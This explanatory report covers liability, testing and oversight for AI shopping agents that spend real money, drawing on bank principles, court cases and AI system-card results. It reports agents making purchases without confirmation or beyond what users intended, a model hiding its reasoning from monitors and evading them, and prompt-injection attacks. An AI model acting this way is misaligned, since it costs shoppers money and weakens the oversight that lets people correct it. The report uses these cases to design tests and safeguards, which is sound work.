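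UK retailers have asked for clearer rules. In the Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail*, a survey of 100 senior finance and risk staff at online retailers, many said they were preparing for agents, but far fewer felt they had the standards or guidance they needed. The report calls for the Mills Review at the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's financial regulator, to address liability. *Agentic commerce and the battleground for new payments infrastructure* (2026), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Bank Underground, asks how payment laws written for predictable behaviour can apply to AI systems whose output varies. The post gives its author's views, not the Bank's policy.

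### What the card networks require

Card networks can fill some gaps in the law because banks and merchants accept their rules by contract. Mondaq reports that Visa requires providers of agent payments to register with it, verify the user's instruction, enforce limits that match what she delegated, and keep records of each transaction. A provider that follows the rules will probably avoid fines from the network, but the user can still sue the provider for exceeding her instructions.

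Mastercard has said less about who pays. Its *Europe is building the foundations for trusted agentic commerce*, a company announcement rather than a set of rules, promotes strong consumer consent and traceable transactions, and describes a live agent purchase that the company carried out with ING and the payments firm Worldline. EMVCo (2026), which manages the technical standards for chip cards, published a draft framework for agent payments on 1 September. The draft focuses on purchases where the customer's intent has to be managed over time, and on how to establish that she delegated authority.

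These efforts would give a bank better evidence. A bank may now see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), which covers a November conference. A signed mandate would help if it included the date, 12 June. If it gave only a price limit and a list of airlines, the bank would find that the agent had complied.

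The agent's provider may hold the only full record of the conversation, and it is also the company the buyer might sue. A rule requiring providers to keep these records helps the buyer only if she, or whoever decides the dispute, can see them.

### Six banks and the missing defendant

In *Building Trust in Agentic Commerce*, published in September 2026, the six banks that warned about weak payment safeguards set out principles on transparency, safety, privacy and data, choice, and interoperability. PYMNTS reported that the banks complained that responsibility for losses is unclear and that dispute procedures leave out some of the parties. In the holiday case, a card dispute would involve the woman, her bank, the airline and the airline's bank, but not necessarily the company whose agent picked the wrong date.

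The banks want every party to take part, with liability depending on where the risk or error entered, according to InfoCom's *Έξι τράπεζες προτείνουν πέντε αρχές για ασφαλείς αγορές μέσω agentic AI* (2026). The provider would therefore be liable for a misread date. PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026) reports that they also want an auditable record that runs from the customer's request to the payment. Their proposal is sensible, but the banks aren't neutral. They handle card disputes, and the proposal would seldom require them to pay for an agent's mistake.

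The principles are voluntary and have no timetable. The banks plan a second paper on how to apply them, according to The Paypers' *Six global banks publish agentic commerce principles*. By then, technology and payment companies may have settled much of the design. Pizzolato (2026) notes in *Are banks falling behind on agentic commerce standards?* that others were already pressing ahead when the banks made their call. The Consumer Bankers Association, a US lobby group, sees possible gaps in the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and the Truth in Lending Act but hasn't called for immediate regulation.

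### Should whoever could prevent the mistake most cheaply pay?

Wagman suggests that the loss could fall on the party able to prevent the harm at the lowest cost, and that rules should settle this before disputes arise. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed this idea in accident law in the 1960s and 1970s. A party that has to pay for an accident has a reason to prevent it.

Suppose the provider could show the customer the dates before any non-refundable booking. Checking them takes her 20 seconds, or about 14 cents of her time at $25 an hour. If the agent gets the dates wrong in one of every 500 such bookings, the average loss on $1,800 flights is $3.60 per booking. A check that catches half of these errors saves an average of $1.80 per booking and costs 14 cents. The provider should add the check, and should arguably cover the loss if it doesn't.

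The answer is less clear for a $10 bus ticket, because the check would cost more than it saved. Nobody could have prevented the mistake at a reasonable cost, so the rule doesn't favor any party. The provider might still be the best one to bear the loss, because it can spread small losses over millions of purchases.

Wagman compares this with the card industry's move to chips. Card networks made whichever party hadn't adopted chips bear certain losses from counterfeit cards, which encouraged shops to upgrade. That rule was easy to apply because a shop either had a chip reader or didn't. Deciding whether the buyer wrote a vague request or the agent misread a clear one takes more work, perhaps more than a $30 order justifies.

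Making the provider pay for every error would avoid that argument, but it would give users a reason to be careless or dishonest. Providers might respond by asking users to confirm every purchase or by raising prices. It might work better if the provider paid only when a purchase contradicts something the user stated in writing, or when it is non-refundable and the agent didn't ask first.

### Loyalty and hidden commissions

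Wagman also proposes a duty of loyalty, which would require an agent's provider to put the user's interests ahead of its own. Financial brokers and advisers already have duties of this kind. OpenAI takes no cut of ChatGPT Wallet purchases for now, but Wagman expects business models to change. The six banks warn that an agent might favour products that earn its provider more or cost less to process.

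Booking the wrong weekend was a failure of competence, which lawyers would treat under a duty of care. A separate duty of loyalty wouldn't have prevented it, since the provider gained nothing from the mistake. Loyalty would have mattered if the agent had also chosen a hotel 40 minutes from the beach because the hotel paid a commission.

It would be difficult to prove that the agent chose the hotel because of the commission, because the agent could cite the hotel's good reviews. An auditor could test this by adapting the method Allouah and colleagues used to study shopping agents, in which they randomly changed listings. The auditor could show an agent the same hotels many times, vary only the commissions, and see whether its choices changed. The auditor would need access to the provider's systems, including any step that ranks the hotels before the model sees them.

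Disclosure is a milder proposal. The banks want customers to know when an agent is involved, whom it acts for and which options are sponsored. They plan to discuss disclosure requirements with policymakers, according to The Standard's *Banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026). EU consumer law already forbids traders from hiding payments for higher search rankings, though it is less clear how this applies to an agent that presents only one hotel.

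Some evidence suggests that disclosure can backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had advisers help other people estimate the value of coins in a jar. When advisers who earned more from high estimates had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough. Software may not exaggerate for the same reasons, but its users could easily trust its advice too much even after a disclosure. A notice that a hotel pays a commission also doesn't tell users which hotel they would otherwise have got.

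### Can a shop turn away a customer's agent?

A shop that expects disputes, or depends on advertising that agents ignore, may prefer not to deal with agents. Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI start-up, in November 2025 over the shopping agent in its Comet browser. NDTV's *Amazon Loses US Court Ban On Perplexity's AI Shopping Tools* reports that Perplexity called the lawsuit an attempt to stop customers from using agents that "don't have eyeballs" for Amazon's advertising.

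Amazon had told Perplexity before the launch that Perplexity's agents weren't welcome. Amazon wanted the agent to identify itself so that Amazon could block it. It sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. In March 2026 a district judge temporarily barred the agent from Amazon's store.

The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted that ban on 4 August. Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, wrote that the hacking law applies to someone who "accesses" a computer. Comet runs on the customer's own machine. It sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and gets instructions back, but those servers never contact Amazon's directly. The court therefore held that the customer accesses Amazon and the agent is her tool. It added that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary shoppers to criminal charges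 for helping Perplexity.

This fits the view that a principal is responsible for what her agent buys, but the court didn't decide that. It limited its ruling to access under the two hacking laws and left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the agent's actions in other contexts, including tort claims. Amazon also argued that the agent might choose worse prices or products and so harm Amazon's reputation. The court found this argument weak, partly because customers had chosen to use the agent and might not blame Amazon.

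Amazon asked the court to reconsider and lost again on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September and had just blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant, from its store. Both moves relied on contract law, a change from Amazon's earlier use of hacking law. Amazon said that Muse didn't identify itself and seemed to store customers' login details. Meta had said at launch that Muse can't see passwords or payment methods.

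At a November hearing, the district judge indicated that at least one claim, about the actions of Perplexity's own employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). In the latest ruling, reported on 1 December, the judge dismissed part of the amended lawsuit but let Amazon proceed with the claims about iPhones and iPads, which it still has to prove (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*).

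The appeals court said in a footnote that its decision doesn't stop Amazon from regulating access through its terms of service. Muse users saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent violates conditions "to which our customers have agreed". A customer who sends an agent to Amazon anyway may be breaking her contract with the shop, even if neither she nor the agent's provider has broken a hacking law.

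## What should be shown before an agent handles real money?

A shopper whose agent books the wrong weekend may never get her money back, so she has good reason to want evidence that it is reliable before she lets it pay. OpenAI publishes some relevant results in system cards, the safety reports it releases with new models. But no company, regulator or standards body seems to have said what an agent must achieve before someone gives it a payment card. The stages and pass marks below are therefore mostly inferences from known failures, with published precedents named where they exist.

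### What OpenAI's tests show about purchases

Before launching Operator in January 2025, OpenAI tested it without safeguards on 100 tasks like those it expected from users. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) reports 13 errors, five of them irreversible or possibly severe. One was a wrong item in a food order, though it is unclear from the card whether anyone paid for it. OpenAI estimates that asking users for confirmation cut the risk from mistakes by about 90%. But in a test of 607 tasks, Operator asked in only 92% of the cases where it should have. In February 2025, it bought eggs for a newspaper columnist without asking for confirmation.

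Later system cards report separate scores for financial transactions. The table shows how often each model checked with the user when it should have. The figures come from OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) and system card for GPT-5.6.

| Model | Before a financial transaction | Before risky actions in general |
|---|---|---|
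| Operator, January 2025 | No separate score | 92% |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | 100% | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking, March 2026 | 100% | 94% |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 100% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | 98% | 93% |

OpenAI introduced a new version of the test with GPT-5.4, so the 2025 scores aren't directly comparable with the later ones. The 2026 scores come without sample sizes, and the drop from 100% to 98% could be due to chance.

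OpenAI's models did worse on a harder test, reported in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The test gave models realistic office and browser tasks with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking items and complicated permissions, but every task had a safe solution. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions was 38.0% without a written policy on when to ask the user and 7.4% with one. Astra's rate was 6.8% without the policy and 4.3% with it.

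OpenAI designed these tasks to cause mistakes, so we can infer little about ordinary shopping from the rates. But Sol asked first in 98% of cases on the confirmation test and still made unauthorised transactions here, so a high confirmation score is evidently weak evidence of how a model handles unclear requests. The written policy is also only an instruction to the model, unlike ChatGPT Wallet's approval screen.

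### Why completed orders are a poor measure

A company selling a shopping agent may want to advertise how many purchases the agent completes, but that count can include purchases that went wrong. Operator's egg order was completed, and BazaarBench's simulated platform recorded sales as complete even when the seller had nothing to deliver.

An agent that completes fewer orders can still cost the shopper much less. For example, if a hasty agent receives 100 requests for $40 items, completes them all and gets five wrong, it wastes up to $200. If a careful agent receives the same requests, it might complete 88, get one wrong, and ask the shopper about the 12 that are unclear. The wrong order wastes up to $40. If each question takes her a minute, answering all 12 uses $5 of her time at $25 an hour, which brings the total to at most $45.

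An agent should buy nothing when no product fits the request or the only seller looks fraudulent. A good test includes such cases and counts not buying as a success.

### What to measure instead

Seven measures cover most of the failures that experiments and real losses have exposed.

| Measure | How to test it | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Match with the request | People compare each order with the request and with saved preferences | No serious mismatch in 300 orders |
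| Budget | Software logs every attempt to exceed the limit, including tax, tips and delivery | No payment over the limit, and attempts in under 1% of orders |
| Price | Testers find the cheapest equivalent offer from a seller they would trust | Average price within 3% of that offer |
| Duplicate or conflicting commitments | Testers delay receipts, interrupt the agent and restart it without its notes | None |
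| False statements | Reviewers check the agent's messages against the facts it had | None that could affect a deal |
| Manipulation | Attackers get repeated attempts and see the agent's replies | No payment to an attacker |
| Referral to the principal | Some tasks need a question and others don't | Asks in 99% of tasks that need a question and at most 10% of those that don't |

OpenAI's cards provide a precedent for testing unauthorised transactions, confirmations and manipulation. The other measures are inferred from failures such as Lobstar Wilde losing the record of its own balance and the invented bids in Vending-Bench. All the pass marks are proposals, and a firm buying medical supplies should set stricter ones than a person buying napkins.

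The referral measure should count unnecessary questions as well as missed ones, because an agent that asks about everything would never miss a necessary question. OpenAI tracked unnecessary requests for confirmation in GPT-5.4. In its developer guide for Astra, OpenAI warns that the model is more likely to ask a question when the answer could change the result, and may stop when the user expects it to carry on. Users would probably welcome that before buying an $1,800 flight but find it annoying when ordering paper towels.

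### Four stages of release

An agent could earn payment access in four stages, each with more at stake.

| Stage | Condition for moving on | Published precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated purchases | 3,000 varied orders with no overspending or duplicates, and a pass on all seven measures | Some testers built mock websites for Operator |
| Real shops with payment disabled | 300 baskets, none seriously wrong | OpenAI tested whether Operator could reach the last step of a payment |
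| Prepaid balance of up to $100, with per-purchase approval | 300 proposed orders, none seriously wrong | ChatGPT Wallet requires approval of every purchase |
| Standing mandate for one type of goods, with named shops and a monthly cap | Monthly failures stay below a set number | OpenAI plans advance authorisation for ChatGPT Wallet |

These precedents support individual steps, but the sequence as a whole, the numbers and the $100 balance are inferences. OpenAI's payment test, for example, measured whether Operator could acquire computing power, not whether it shopped well.

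Agents should be tested in simulation first, because it is inexpensive and testers can attack the agent without hurting anyone. But a simulated shop may lack the confusing menus, sold-out sizes and delivery fees added late in checkout that real shops have. The agent should then fill baskets at real shops while software outside the model blocks the payment. There should be no sign of the block until the agent submits the order, since models may behave differently when a situation looks like a test.

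At $40 an order, 150 volunteers with $100 each could place the 300 orders in the third stage. Testers should count mistakes in the orders the agent proposes, before anyone rejects them, because volunteers who catch mistakes would otherwise make a bad agent look good.

Inattentive volunteers would also make the agent look good, because they would approve mistakes without reporting them. Testers could measure how many mistakes volunteers miss by adding a few deliberately wrong orders to the approval screen, with payment blocked. If volunteers reject half of these orders, the agent has probably made about twice as many mistakes as they reported.

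An agent with a standing mandate may overstep its authority more often as tasks accumulate, which tests of single purchases can't reveal. OpenAI gave its always-on "dots" agents a series of related tasks in which the limits of their authority often changed. Moderate violations, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one, occurred in 8.6% of runs with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% of runs with ten. OpenAI saw no severe breaches. Before an agent gets a standing mandate, testers should therefore simulate months of orders in one continuous run and cancel a mandate or change the budget partway through.

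### What 300 clean purchases prove

If an agent fails in a share *p* of purchases, and the purchases are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* purchases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%. For 300 purchases it is

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099,

or about 1%. An agent that really fails once in 100 purchases would pass this test about one time in 20.

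Suppose a service with many customers makes 1,000 purchases a month at $40 each. If 1% fail, that is about ten failures, or $400 if each one loses the full price. The service might still be worthwhile, since the 990 good orders are worth $1,980 if each saves a customer $2 of effort. But ten people bear the $400 loss, and they may not care that the other customers benefited.

| Purchases with no failures | 95% upper bound | Failures this permits per 1,000 purchases |
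|---|---|---|
| 8 | 31% | 312 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 95 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 10 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 |

The first row is realistic. OpenAI checked by hand whether ChatGPT agent would mistakenly share sensitive data, and the agent passed all eight tests. That result is reassuring only if other evidence supports it. For other tests in the same system card, OpenAI warns that its method for calculating confidence intervals can make them too narrow when a model almost always passes or almost always fails.

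Requiring zero failures often fails good agents. An agent that errs on average once in 500 purchases would pass the 300-purchase test only 55% of the time. A 473-purchase test that allows one failure gives the same 1% bound, and this agent would pass it about 76% of the time.

The test is too lenient if a developer can repeat it until the agent passes. An agent that fails 1% of the time has about an even chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts. Testers should report every attempt and use new purchases each time.

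### Where the calculation breaks down

The formula treats each purchase as a separate draw, but agents tend to repeat their mistakes. Suppose testers write 30 requests and run each one ten times. If the agent always succeeds or always fails on a given request, the 300 runs contain only 30 independent results, and the upper bound is 9.5%. For partial correlation, statisticians often divide the number of runs by

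1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*,

where *m* is the number of runs per request and *ρ* is the correlation between them. With ten runs each and a correlation of 0.5, 300 runs are worth about 55, which gives an upper bound of about 5%.

In its test of dots, OpenAI sent the agents 16,600 malicious emails and recorded no successful attacks. If the emails were independent, the upper bound on the success rate would be about one in 5,500. But OpenAI delivered them in 100 batches of 166. If one weakness could let every attack in a batch succeed, the effective sample size is only 100, and the upper bound rises to 3%. An OpenAI system wrote all the attacks, so the batches may all have missed the same weaknesses.

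When failures are correlated, the losses also come in bursts. A service that averages ten failures a month might have none for nine months and then 100 in the tenth, when a popular shop redesigns its checkout.

Adversaries cause a different problem because they choose which pages the agent sees. Three hundred orders from honest shops are almost no evidence of how an agent will handle a fake one. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, tested Astra with 1,810 attacks selected from earlier contests. It estimated an 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts in a scenario would succeed, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks of this type. The two companies used different attacks, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but testing only one attempt will miss some weaknesses.

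The test attacks also have to be new to the agent. OpenAI drew its prompt injection tests for GPT-5.4 from the same data it had used for training, and it acknowledges that the tests don't show how well the model would handle unfamiliar attacks.

Model updates can make any result obsolete, because a newer model may be better overall but worse at what a shopper needs. ChatGPT agent refused 89% of high-stakes financial tasks such as account transfers, while a version of the older Operator had refused 98%. In coding tests, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended.

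### What sends an agent back a stage

No source sets rules for withdrawing payment access in this way, but the failures above suggest some.

- A payment over the limit, or one an attacker caused, sends the agent back to simulation. So does a false statement made to win a deal.
- A new model version goes through simulation and the 300 baskets at real shops before it can pay, and so does a major change to the agent's tools or instructions.
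- After a duplicate order, the agent loses the ability to pay until someone has fixed the cause and tested the repair.
- A new type of goods or shop requires per-purchase approval, even if the agent has a standing mandate for something else.
- An order that nobody can reconstruct from the records also returns the agent to per-purchase approval.

Ordinary mistakes need a numerical rule because even a good agent will make some. For example, a service making 1,000 purchases a month might accept a failure rate of one in 500, or an average of two failures a month. It could go back to requiring approval for each purchase whenever it finds six or more failures in a month. An agent failing at the accepted rate would trigger this rule by chance about one month in 60. If its failure rate rose to 1%, it would trigger the rule in about 93% of months.

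This assumes that failures are independent and that someone notices them. The second assumption is more doubtful, because a shopper who receives earbuds instead of headphones will complain, but one who overpays by $18 may never find out.

### Records for reconstructing a purchase

When the woman who wanted over-ear headphones receives earbuds, an investigator needs five records to find out why.

1. **Instruction:** her exact words, her saved preferences, and the limits in force at the time.
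2. **Options seen:** the listings the agent read, in order, with their prices and any messages from sellers.
3. **Approval:** what the screen showed her, when she approved it and how.
4. **Model version:** the exact version, with the developer's instructions and the tools available.
5. **Payment:** the amount, merchant, token and receipt, followed by any delivery or refund.

If she wrote "over-ear" and the listing plainly described earbuds, the agent made the mistake. If the listing called them over-ear headphones, the shop made it. If she wrote only "headphones", her request was vague, and the approval record shows whether she had a fair chance to notice that they were earbuds.

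Two of the five have support in published advice. Kossmann told Help Net Security that firms should be able to show what an agent was allowed to do and what it did. He also wants logs showing why an agent chose a supplier. But a model's explanation may be invented, so the list of options it chose from is more useful. With that list and the same model version, an investigator could rerun the choice 20 times and see how often the agent picks earbuds.

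The model's name isn't enough to identify the version. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) describes an August update that gave ChatGPT a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol while Codex and ChatGPT Work kept the July one. Shops have a similar problem identifying agents. According to AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*, the agent's requests can carry a generic label resembling the Chrome browser's, so its cryptographic signature is a better identifier.

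Software outside the model should write these records as the events happen, because an agent that summarises its own purchases may leave out its mistakes. Providers should keep the records at least until the period for disputing a charge has passed. They also need to protect the records, which show what a person buys and how much that person is willing to pay. Kossmann expects criminals to want this information.

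### Who should watch the agent?

A supervisor that runs on the same model as the agent may approve the same bad deals, as Anthropic found in Project Vend. Ordinary code should therefore do as much of the monitoring as possible, including checks on totals, duplicates and approved sellers.

Code can't easily tell whether a gift suits a ten-year-old, so some checks need a language model, preferably one from another company. Nobody appears to have measured how much such a check helps with purchases. OpenAI has a separate model review some of its agents' actions, including financial commitments. In tests on deliberately difficult cases, that reviewer did somewhat worse when it was unclear whether the user had authorised the action, and shoppers would often need help in those cases.

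The monitor should have access to the orders and messages as well as the agent's written reasoning. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information in its reasoning and could sometimes evade monitors when told to. With dots, evasion stayed close to zero when a specialised monitor could see everything the agent did.

People should also check a random sample of purchases, because complaints don't reveal overpriced orders. If ten of 1,000 purchases are wrong, a reviewer who examines 50 has about a 40% chance of finding at least one. Examining 260 raises the chance to about 95%. Reviewing that many is a lot of work for low-priced items such as paper towels, so a service might sample expensive orders more heavily.

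### How published guidance compares

Singapore's guidance is the closest to this staged approach. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, a January 2026 government announcement from MDDI, describes the framework as the first comprehensive guide for organisations deploying agents. FutureCIO's *Singapore unveils new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* reports that the framework recommends limits on an agent's autonomy and tools, human approval at significant checkpoints, baseline testing and access only to approved services. These recommendations cover agents in general, and CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos* describes them as best practice. Fintech News Singapore reported that the agency behind the framework planned separate guidelines on testing agents for safety and reliability.

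The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched a programme on agent standards in February 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026). The deadlines for taking part fell in March and April, according to the law firm Pillsbury. ExecutiveGov reported that the programme's priorities are industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agents' security and identity, with guidance to follow. These priorities don't include testing whether an agent buys the right thing.

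Financial regulators have mostly addressed the subject through the firms they supervise. In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on how financial institutions should manage risks from AI, including agents. Such guidelines could apply more easily to a bank that offers a shopping agent than to a technology company that supplies one.

Kossmann gives businesses more specific advice about money, recommending spending limits, restrictions on suppliers and goods, permissions that expire, and a way for people to stop the agent immediately. These controls limit what an agent may do but don't set a maximum failure rate. OpenAI's cards report failure rates, but from tests the company mostly designed and ran itself. Independent testers could try different companies' agents on the same set of purchases and publish the results so that shoppers could compare them.
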